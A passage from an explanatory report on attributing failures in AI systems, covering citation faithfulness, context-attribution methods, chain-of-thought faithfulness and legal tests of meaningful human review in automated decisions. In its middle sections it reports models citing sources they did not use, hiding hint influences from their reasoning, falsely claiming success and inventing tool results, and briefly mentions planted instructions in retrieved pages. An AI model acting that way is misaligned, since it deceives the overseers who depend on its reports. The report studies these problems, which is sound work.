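Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses lead to repairs that work. The system had traced many failures to the prompt because the assistant asked needless questions, so they changed the prompt. With one model, the number of replies that asked a question fell from 68 to 37 out of 288, but the number that failed to ask for a missing detail rose from 17 to 24. For a gap in the documentation, they wrote a new page and gave it directly to the model. The share of expected facts in its answers rose from 7.0% to 20.2%, compared with 6.0% when the model got an unrelated page of the same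 size. This is close to the swap test on a single component, and it supports the diagnosis of missing knowledge. Neither repair had gone into the live assistant, where the gain from the new page could be smaller because the test skipped the retrieval step.

### Repair, blame and correct decisions

An engineer can use a tracer that is often wrong, because a wrong suspicion wastes only the time it takes to check. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, Duan and colleagues' program ranked the labelled step first in 37.5% of cases and in its top three in 77.8%, and an engineer can read three steps quickly. *AgenTracer* reports that feedback from its tracer improved existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. A diagnosis can also be useful without finding the original cause, and Canale and Soulis score one only by whether acting on it works.

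Errors in tracing single failures also matter less when an engineer looks at many failures together. In a wider set of questions to AskALCF, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were already in the documentation, so the team can reasonably work on retrieval next without being sure about any one answer.

Blame is assigned case by case, and even the best method tested on Who&When names the wrong agent more than a quarter of the time, judged against labels that other experts might dispute. The errors may also affect some parts of the system more than others. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works and other records and found that many apparent failures of the model start elsewhere in the system. If the lender used a tracer that tended to attribute failures to the model, the model's supplier would get complaints that should go to the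 supplier of the income data. A tracer's result is a good reason to rerun the case with the identified part changed, but it is a poor basis for making anyone pay for the failure.

These benchmarks provide very little evidence about correct decisions because they contain only failures, and their main task, identifying which mistake to correct, has no obvious equivalent when the result was right. Some tracers still report mistakes in successful runs. In the experiment with the two annotators, judges built on GPT-6 named a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, while one annotator did so in none and the other in one. Judges built on GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3, by contrast, found no mistake in 11 and 13 of the 47 failed runs, respectively. Naagarajan and Streif's detector only has to tell whether a run failed, but its alerts can also be mostly false when failures are rare. If 5% of runs fail and it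 flags a tenth of the successful ones, three out of four alerts are false.

AskALCF does examine good answers, and it records "no failure" only when there is evidence that the passages were sufficient and that the answer was correct and faithful to them. That doesn't establish that the passages made the answer correct. Finding out which parts a success depended on would require introducing an error into one part at a time and checking whether the system still succeeded. Who&When Pro did much the same by inserting errors into successful runs, but it kept only the runs that then failed.

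## Retrieved documents, model memory and the model's own account

When an assistant such as AskALCF answers correctly, the facts may come from the passages it retrieved or from what its language model learned in training. The answer reads the same either way. A log shows which passages the model received, but not whether they affected the answer.

### How a citation gets onto the page

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, couples a retriever, which finds relevant documents, with a generator, usually a language model, which writes the answer, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains. A typical system works like this:

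1. The builder splits the documents into short passages and indexes them.
2. When a question arrives, the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it and keeps the best few, often five.
3. The program numbers these passages and puts them in the model's prompt with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and adds the number of a passage after each sentence.

In the last step, the model generates the citation the same way it generates the rest of its text, so nothing guarantees that the cited passage is the one that shaped the sentence. The link is even looser in systems that search for a supporting source only after the model has finished writing.

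*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the document was among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and one retrieved passage reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin". A model that learned this in training may write "Berlin" from memory, then look for a passage that agrees and cite it. That citation is correct but not faithful. The paper calls this post-rationalization.

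If a model answers from memory but cites a retrieved document, someone who only wants to know a country's capital has no reason to care where the answer came from. But suppose an AI assistant for a lender's staff answers a question about lending rules from memory and cites the current rule book. The citation is correct until the lender changes the rule. After that, the assistant may keep giving the old answer while citing the new rule book.

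### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took a short phrase that the model had written and cited, pasted it onto the end of another document, and asked the question again. A model that cites what it used should ignore the pasted phrase. Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

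Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

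The researchers also checked what the model cited without any pasted words. When they pasted words into documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, it cited those documents again 79% to 90% of the time. Without the pasted words, it cited them 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen documents it cited. The earlier figure of 55% for Command R+ may be inflated in the same way.

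For relevant documents that the model hadn't cited, the pasted words moved 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of citations on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 2.9% on a set about web pages. These rates are well below 57%, perhaps because the model was different or because Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation only if it was attached to the same claim. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did about as badly. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points.

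The test can err in both directions. A citation that changes after someone tampers with the prompt may have been faithful before the tampering. A model that answers from memory and then cites the best-matching passage will pass if it keeps citing that passage.

### Attribution by removal

A more direct method is to remove passages and see how the answer changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that many later papers build on or use for comparison. It aims to find the text that caused the model to make a statement, whether or not that text supports it. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, removing passages can still identify the misread sentence, even though no source supports the false statement.

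The method takes a finished answer, R, to a question, Q, and works as follows:

1. Split the retrieved text into d pieces, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random subset of the pieces. Record the choice as a list v, with vᵢ = 1 if piece i stays and 0 if it goes.
3. Run the model on the remaining text and compute f(v), the probability that it would now write R.
4. Convert the probability to log-odds, g(v) = ln[f(v) / (1 − f(v))]. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a linear model, while log-odds have no limits.
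5. Repeat this n times, then find the baseline b and the weights wᵢ that minimise

Σⱼ [g(vⱼ) − b − Σᵢ wᵢvⱼᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The squared term measures how badly the linear model predicts the log-odds. The λ term is a penalty that pushes small weights to exactly zero, a technique known as LASSO. LASSO suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of piece i.

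In an invented example, a lender's assistant answers "No" when an employee asks whether someone three months into a job can get a loan. Passage A states the six-month rule, passage B is a memo that alludes to it, and passage C lists opening hours.

| Passages left in | Probability of the same answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 95% | 3 |
| A and C | 88% | 2 |
| B | 27% | −1 |
| C | 12% | −2 |

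Without the penalty, the weights that fit these figures are 4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, with a baseline of −2. So the answer came mostly from the rule itself. The baseline means that the model would have a 12% probability of giving this answer with no passages.

Deleting one passage at a time would be simpler, but it is another but-for test, with the same weakness. If two passages both state the rule, deleting either one changes almost nothing. Random subsets sometimes leave out both, so each passage gets some of the credit.

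Random deletion can also take fewer runs than deleting each sentence in turn. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences, instead of 98. Each run only scores an existing answer, which takes less compute than writing a new one. The compute still adds up in long conversations with an AI agent. *Tokengeist* (2026) gives a figure of 64 passes over the whole conversation for each attribution, compared with one pass for methods that read the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that control how much each word draws on the others. But attention is unreliable for attribution. In the tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, it did nearly as well as ContextCite on one model and quite poorly on another. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method meant to improve on this by learning how to use the attention weights.

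ContextCite also needs the probability that a model gives each word, which suppliers of closed models often withhold. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) offers an alternative for these models, which might be the only option for a lender that rents its model.

### How good the scores are

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared ContextCite with three later methods. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of deleting each passage, partly by using a smaller model to discard unpromising ones. TracLLM searches long texts for the influential parts, and TokenShapley scores individual words with a method based on the Shapley value. These are the results for the largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, with 1 as the best possible score:

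| Method | Predicting the effect of random deletions | Finding the passages needed for correct answers | Same ranking after the model learns the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

ContextCite scores highest in the first column partly because its weights come from fitting random deletions. The second column measures both whether the three highest-scoring passages are enough for the model to answer correctly and whether its accuracy falls without them. TracLLM scores highest in that column, so it may be the better choice for someone who cares whether an answer is right and not just how probable its exact wording was.

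ContextCite is also good at finding planted instructions. When a retrieved page contained hidden instructions on what to say and the model followed them, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. It can therefore help an overseer who suspects that someone has tampered with a document.

None of the four methods comes with a guarantee for modern language models. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, developed one that does. It estimates the effect of deleting each piece to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of model evaluations that grows in proportion to

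√log(1/ε) / ε

Halving the allowed error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations, but a longer prompt doesn't increase it. The paper also proves that no method of the same general kind can do better. The guarantee holds only if the effects of deleting many pieces together meet a precise condition called stability. Experiments with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, were consistent with that condition.

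### When memory and the document agree

A passage can score low because it was irrelevant, or because the model had learned the same fact in training, so deleting the passage changed nothing. In the example above, a model that had already learned the lender's six-month rule would have a high baseline, and passage A would score close to zero even though it states the answer exactly.

Trinh and colleagues tested whether the scores can distinguish these cases. They trained models on one collection of cybersecurity texts but not on another, then gave them questions with three passages from each collection. They adapted all four attribution methods to label each passage as already learned or new. The best accuracy was about 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels record only whether a model had been trained on a passage, not whether a particular answer came from memory. Still, a lender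 couldn't use any of these scores to show that its assistant had relied on the rule book.

If the model also learned a fact in training, removing the retrieved passage that states it leaves the learned fact in place. An engineer can switch off a business rule to test its effect, but it is difficult to delete a single fact from a trained model.

### When they contradict each other

When a retrieved document contradicts the model's memory, the answer shows which one the model followed. Researchers have used such cases to measure how often models follow each source, but their results seem to conflict. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues wrote fluent passages containing false claims, and models followed those claims about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric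 Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the passages, since swapping one name often leaves a text incoherent.

Jeripity Venkata then asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and showed them a one-sentence document that gave a wrong answer. In one condition, the models saw the document and the question together. In another, they answered from memory before seeing the document. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, they were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often they gave the document's answer.

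| Model | Document alone | After answering from memory | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When instructed to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time. The person who writes the instructions therefore has more influence over which source the model uses than the document or the model's memory does, and a disclosure that names only "the document" omits the instructions' role.

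How well a model has learned a fact also affects whether it adopts the document's answer. After answering from memory, GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer for 94.6% of obscure subjects but 71.0% of well-known ones. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced a wrong guess. The high rates in the table therefore probably overstate how easily a document can displace a fact the model has learned well.

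The way a claim reaches the model can also matter. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports experiments in which Claude Opus 5 had to choose a code. It adopted a false one in 14 of 24 trials when a tool returned the code, and in 15 of 24 when the result was marked as unchecked. It never did so when the code appeared only in one of its own earlier messages. A repeat four days later gave 7 of 24 for the tool result, so the rate is unstable. In a further experiment, plain text in the prompt worked at least as well as a tool result (60 of 60 trials against 57 of 60).

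The documents in these studies concerned film directors and arbitrary codes. Models follow sources less closely on sensitive subjects. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models reason when they are supposed to follow a source that conflicts with their safety training. In 65.1% of its reasoning records, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, at 81.3%. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* treats Claude's pattern as more dangerous than GPT-4o's because the reasoning looks responsible to anyone monitoring it. But Claude's stated reasoning is much more useful than GPT-4o's unmentioned departures to someone trying to find out which source determined the answer.

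### Asking the model

The easiest way to find out what a model relied on is to ask it, or to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models now write before they answer. Researchers usually test whether these accounts are accurate by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model answers differently without the hint, the hint changed the outcome, and an accurate account should include it.

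*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 test of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. With a range that wide, a general statement about whether models report their influences honestly would mean little. The measurement is also rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

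People who read only a model's final answer can miss influences that appear in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who reads only the answer would therefore miss the hint about two thirds of the time, while someone who also reads the reasoning would miss it about one time in eight. However, these figures come from keyword searches, and a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it followed it.

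Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used a stricter standard. They gave 15 open-weight models questions about contested subjects, along with evidence of what the user believed. When an answer leaned toward the user's view, they checked whether the reasoning contained an explicit decision to tailor it. The same evidence text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, as an email or browsing history would. For every model, the reasoning contained such a decision 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the evidence came from a tool.

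This is a problem for hybrid systems because retrieved documents often reach the model through tools. The figures may overstate the problem somewhat, since some answers could have favored the user's view for other reasons. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap in unreported influence between the two channels for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models reported less of the influence of the user's message.

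A model's written reasoning can also be wrong about the steps that led to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases in which a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning and still reaches the right answer without correcting it. Following the written steps would have given a different result, so something else must have produced the answer.

Checking that a model understood a document doesn't show that it acted on the document. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, studied fast models that pick an agent's next action from a list. When the researchers changed a policy, the models could report the new rule correctly but acted on it in only 22% to 72% of cases. So an assistant may quote the lender's rule perfectly without having applied it.

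### Reports of tools that never ran

A model may also report using a tool or completing a task when it didn't. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 models gave wrong results. The share of those runs with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

The surrounding program partly caused these failures. In 462 of 469 wrong runs by commercial models in which no tool ran, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in a single output. The program read the final answer first and stopped, so it never sent the request, and the answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's result. Switching to the supplier's own format for tool calls raised the share of runs in which one model called tools from 61% to 93.5%.

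A tool can also run and return nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes a test for this case. The model must look up an exact value, but the tool returns an unusable reply. A judge then decides whether the model reported the failure, refused, hedged or made up a value.

Instructions help more with this problem than with stated reasoning. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave six models tasks they couldn't complete because a tool was blocked, and people labelled the 3,600 responses.

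| Instructions to the model | Claimed success falsely | Invented details | Gave a useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Be open about failures | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Follow a structured format for reporting evidence | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

All of these tasks were impossible, so the figures don't show whether the strict format would make models too cautious about tasks they had completed. If the system records every tool call, an overseer can check the trace instead of relying on the model's account. A claim to have checked the income database is false if the complete trace contains no call to it. The same caution applies to a chatbot's statement about which model it is.

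### Training models to predict themselves

Self-reports have some value. The best model in Young's test acknowledged nine in ten hints, and training can make models better at reporting what would change their answers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompt to discover the cause. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed them "a" and "b".

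The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train two models to answer yes or no to questions like "If the parameters had other names, would your answer change?" Both improved substantially on new cases, including some from a different source. They also got better at detecting when a hint had changed their answer, although the training hadn't targeted hints.

This doesn't mean that the models had learned to look inside themselves, because a different model trained on the same data about the first one predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that only read the conversation, did about as well as the trained models. Giving Opus three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve its predictions. Training on explanations in the model's own words had mixed results. The explanations helped weak models predict what the trained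 model would do, but misled strong ones with confident claims that were often wrong.

A trained yes-or-no answer is therefore best treated as a prediction from a well-informed outsider. An engineer can use it to choose which passage to remove first, then rerun the model without that passage. For a single question, thirty runs with the passage and thirty without will usually cost very little. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' system, with 5 to 15 edits, cost about one or two dollars.

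## When a human reviewer counts as the one who decided

An engineer can test how a document affects a model's output by running the model thirty times with it and thirty times without it, but nobody can run that test on an employee who confirmed a loan refusal. Courts and regulators still have to determine whether such an employee made the decision, because in Europe the applicant's rights depend on it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on London councils, describes two legal roles for human review. It helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and it is a compliance task under data protection law.

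### Where the person stands

A person can enter a hybrid system at several points, and the point of entry determines what the machine is left to do. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers most of these points in its 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*

| The person's position | What the machine settles alone | Does the person count under the ICO's draft? |
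|---|---|---|
| Approves or changes every proposal before it takes effect | What to propose and, often, what the reviewer sees | Yes, if the review is real |
| Sees only flagged cases | Every case that it doesn't flag, and which ones to flag | Only in the flagged cases |
| Watches and can step in | Every case in which nobody steps in | Probably not in those cases |
| Hears appeals | The original decision, which stands unless someone objects | No |
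| Designs the system or types in the data | The whole decision | No |

The answer in the third row is an inference from the ICO's view that a person should apply its criteria to every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because some people's cases never get one. The ICO's example for appeals is a bank whose software sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. It treats those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement, because a staff member must be involved before the bank applies the decision.

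The applicant in the loan case belongs in the second row. Staff reviewed the decision on her loan, but the lender refuses riskier applicants without any review, so the statement "our staff review lending decisions" is false for those applicants.

### The prohibition in Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody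 objects.

The word "solely" gives companies a reason to put an employee at the end of the process, because the prohibition no longer applies if the employee's involvement counts. European data protection authorities anticipated this. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises their guidelines as requiring that the review be more than symbolic and that the reviewer have both the authority and the competence to change the decision.

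*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) surveys how regulators have assessed human review under Article 22. In 2021, a Portuguese university planned to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and scored the likelihood of fraud. Professors would decide whether to investigate. The Portuguese regulator found this human involvement insufficient because the university had given the professors no guidance on interpreting the scores, and they might routinely approve the system's verdicts. That same year, the Spanish regulator found that Article 22 did not apply to Caixabank, because its employees used customer profiles but exercised their own judgment on credit and prices. The rest of the GDPR still applies when a human decides, and the regulator fined Caixabank €6 million for failing to inform customers properly and for invalid consent.

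Mike concludes that a reviewer with no criteria for departing from the machine's output, and no authority to do so, is equivalent to no reviewer. That seems right, but having criteria isn't enough, since Uber lost its case even though its reviewers had written protocols.

### The Uber drivers

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Its software had flagged them using dozens of rules, and Uber said that two members of its risk team had to agree before it closed an account. A court in Amsterdam ruled on the case on 11 March 2021 (WageIndicator, *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*). According to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court relied on Uber's explanation of the procedure and found that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

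The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers in April 2023. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, reports its finding that the staff's part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Several things counted against Uber:

- Its own privacy statement described the deactivation of fraudulent users as an automated decision.
- Its messages to the three drivers were in general terms and didn't identify what they had done.
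- Nothing showed that anyone had contacted them or let them respond.
- The court had no examples or figures of cases in which staff had spoken to a blocked driver and then decided whether to close the account, according to a second summary, WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*.

Biber says the court also considered the risk team's location in Kraków. Location is weak evidence by itself, since an employee can read a file as well in Kraków as in Amsterdam.

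The fourth driver lost. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview is better evidence than two approvals because it can bring in facts that the software doesn't have, but it isn't proof, since an employee can conduct one after the decision has already been made.

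Both courts heard about the same procedure. The first accepted a description of it, while the second wanted to know what staff had done in these drivers' cases. For a company, a process diagram that includes a human reviewer may carry very little weight in court without a record of what that reviewer did. In October 2023 a court found that Uber hadn't complied with the Court of Appeal's ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

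In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, following a complaint to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says the fine covers temporary blocks on drivers suspected of fraud, and both temporary and permanent blocks on drivers with low ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions, which date from 2018 to 2022 according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber is appealing. Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports Uber's claim that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

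The fine extends the reasoning of the 2023 case to an earlier step, the temporary block, which the regulator also treated as a decision. The appeal judges had looked at the final closure of an account, where Uber could at least point to its risk team. A careful review can later restore a blocked account, but the driver has already lost the income from the days in between.

In a Dutch class action, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets it. Uber can't have an employee approve every ride in the seconds available, so if the foundation wins, Uber would have to rely on one of the three exceptions or change how it assigns work.

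### When the score is already the decision

In the SCHUFA case, the people who acted last did not work for the company that produced the score. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied negative information about a woman identified in court papers as OQ to a company that then refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA about the data behind this, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

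In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank decided, SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, wouldn't have to explain its logic to OQ, the loan applicant. The bank couldn't explain it either, because it generally doesn't know how the score works.

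The ruling distinguishes the component that decided from the one that acted last. It also changes who is accountable, because SCHUFA itself must now qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22.

The CJEU gave no percentage threshold for "strongly", though "almost all cases" is clearly enough. Reviewers can also agree with a score at a high rate without deferring to it. If loan officers read every file thoroughly and people with low scores usually do have unpaid debts, the officers would refuse nearly all of them for reasons of their own. To find out whether the score determined the results, an investigator would have to look at files where the score is low but everything else is good.

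It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single company. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, whereas the lender in the loan case calculates its own risk scores. Mike reads the ruling broadly, arguing that an intermediate output counts wherever it materially shapes the result. If the lender rents its model from a software company, the facts are much closer to SCHUFA's. The lender always refuses above 0.35, so there it clearly draws strongly on the score. Inside the reviewer's band, whether it does so depends on how often reviewers depart from the proposal, and why.

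### The UK's new test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Information Commissioner's Office says profiling is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge.

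Article 22C, in force since February 2026, requires an organisation that takes a significant decision this way to tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. With these safeguards in place, the organisation can automate most decisions. The main restrictions concern sensitive data, such as health records, and one of the legal grounds for using personal data.

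A symbolic reviewer therefore matters less in the UK than in the EU, where finding that the reviewer doesn't count can make the decision unlawful. In the UK, that finding usually entitles the applicant to the safeguards.

The ICO's criteria for a meaningful reviewer are more detailed than anything in the statute. The reviewer should assess the decision while the result can still change, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. The employee in the loan case acted in time and could have overturned the proposal. But he never opened the income record, and his screen didn't show its date, so he probably fails the criterion on relevant data, though much of the fault lies with whoever designed the screen.

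Article 22D, in *Rights of the data subject*, also lets a minister make regulations stating that certain kinds of decision do or don't have meaningful human involvement. If a minister used this power for lending, a lender could rely on the regulation instead of showing what its reviewers do.

Before any of this applies, there has to be a decision, and the ICO excludes some simple rules. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept and its system rejects the others, the ICO says that a person made the decision. The Finnish regulator was stricter in 2019. Mike recounts that the lender Svea Ekonomi automatically excluded credit applicants based on an age threshold, and the regulator applied Article 22 even though people had chosen the threshold. The two positions are compatible if the test is whether the rule evaluates a person. An age limit on credit does, because it treats age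 as a sign of whether someone will pay, but a shop learns almost nothing about a customer from the type of card. On that reading, the lender can't avoid the law by pointing to the committee that set its limit of 0.30.

### A letter that wasn't a decision

In an Australian case, the lack of human thought worked against the person affected. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich's accountant asked the tax office to waive about $335,000 of interest on a tax debt. An officer typed some details into a system that produces letters from templates, and did not read the resulting letter before it went out. The letter said the tax office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest. The last statement of account had listed the whole debt as $1,156,787.72, so the tax office appeared to be giving up about $318,000. Pintarich paid the lump sum by the deadline. In 2016 the tax office told him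 that it would waive only a very small part of the interest.

He sued, and the Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But the majority held that the tax office had made no decision to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through a mental process of reaching that conclusion. Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* notes that the system didn't let the officer change the text of the letter or the interest calculation.

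The dissenting judge, Kerr, accepted that decisions generally involve thought and then an outward act, but denied that they always do. Someone can make a decision without explicitly thinking about it, or one that differs from what they intended. Kerr gave the example of the rule that lets judges correct slips in their own rulings, where an unintended ruling is still a ruling until the judge corrects it.

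The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in *Pintarich* in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). The tax office has since taken the view that waiving interest requires both a mental process and communication of the result (Sladen Legal, *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*). *Deliberation and automation* uses the case to argue for a more flexible, modern reading of the word "decision".

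Article 22 protects people when no person has thought about the decision, whereas the absence of such a person left Pintarich with nothing to rely on. The majority's approach could also let an authority disown an automated letter that favours a citizen and enforce one that doesn't. On the other hand, according to the officer's note of their call, he had told Pintarich that the tax office was still considering the interest. Holding the tax office to the letter would have let the wording of a template settle a dispute over hundreds of thousands of dollars. A system that an authority had built to decide on waivers would be a harder case, and a court might well treat it differently.

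Requiring human thought can also help citizens. Biber describes an Italian algorithm that assigned thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. In 2019 an administrative court in Lazio held that such software may only assist officials and can never fully replace their judgment. Like the Australian majority, the court required human thought for public decisions, but it did so to stop the state from relying on its software's output.

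### What reviewers do

The best-known figure for review time comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which reported in March 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the refusals took about 100 hours in total. A system called PxDx had first picked out claims where the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis. Cigna disputed the account and described PxDx as a simple sorting tool for speeding up payments. Patients brought a class action, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge was deciding whether the patients had an arguable case, so the ruling didn't settle what the doctors had done.

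Reviewers with more time may still defer to the machine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this by having 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Even experts with full authority and the image in front of them were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion.

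In the German screening programme, by contrast, radiologists rejected more than half of the software's alerts. One reason may be that they had already marked the image as normal when the alert came and were reluctant to change their judgment. Many of the rejections were probably also correct, since even among the alerts they accepted, fewer than one in five led to a confirmed cancer. An override rate therefore depends on how accurate the software is as well as how independent the reviewer is.

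### Telling a review from a signature

The cases and experiments suggest four kinds of evidence that a reviewer really decided, though each can mislead: access to the facts, authority, time, and overrides that tend to occur when the machine is wrong.

A reviewer needs access to facts that could show the machine is wrong, and the machine's data may not include them. In one of the ICO's examples, software flags an employee for lateness, and a personnel manager reviews the clocking-in data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the clock runs ten minutes fast, the manager will confirm every false report unless someone asks the employee. This is why the interview with the fourth Uber driver mattered. Access also proves little if the reviewer doesn't use it, and the loan reviewer didn't use theirs.

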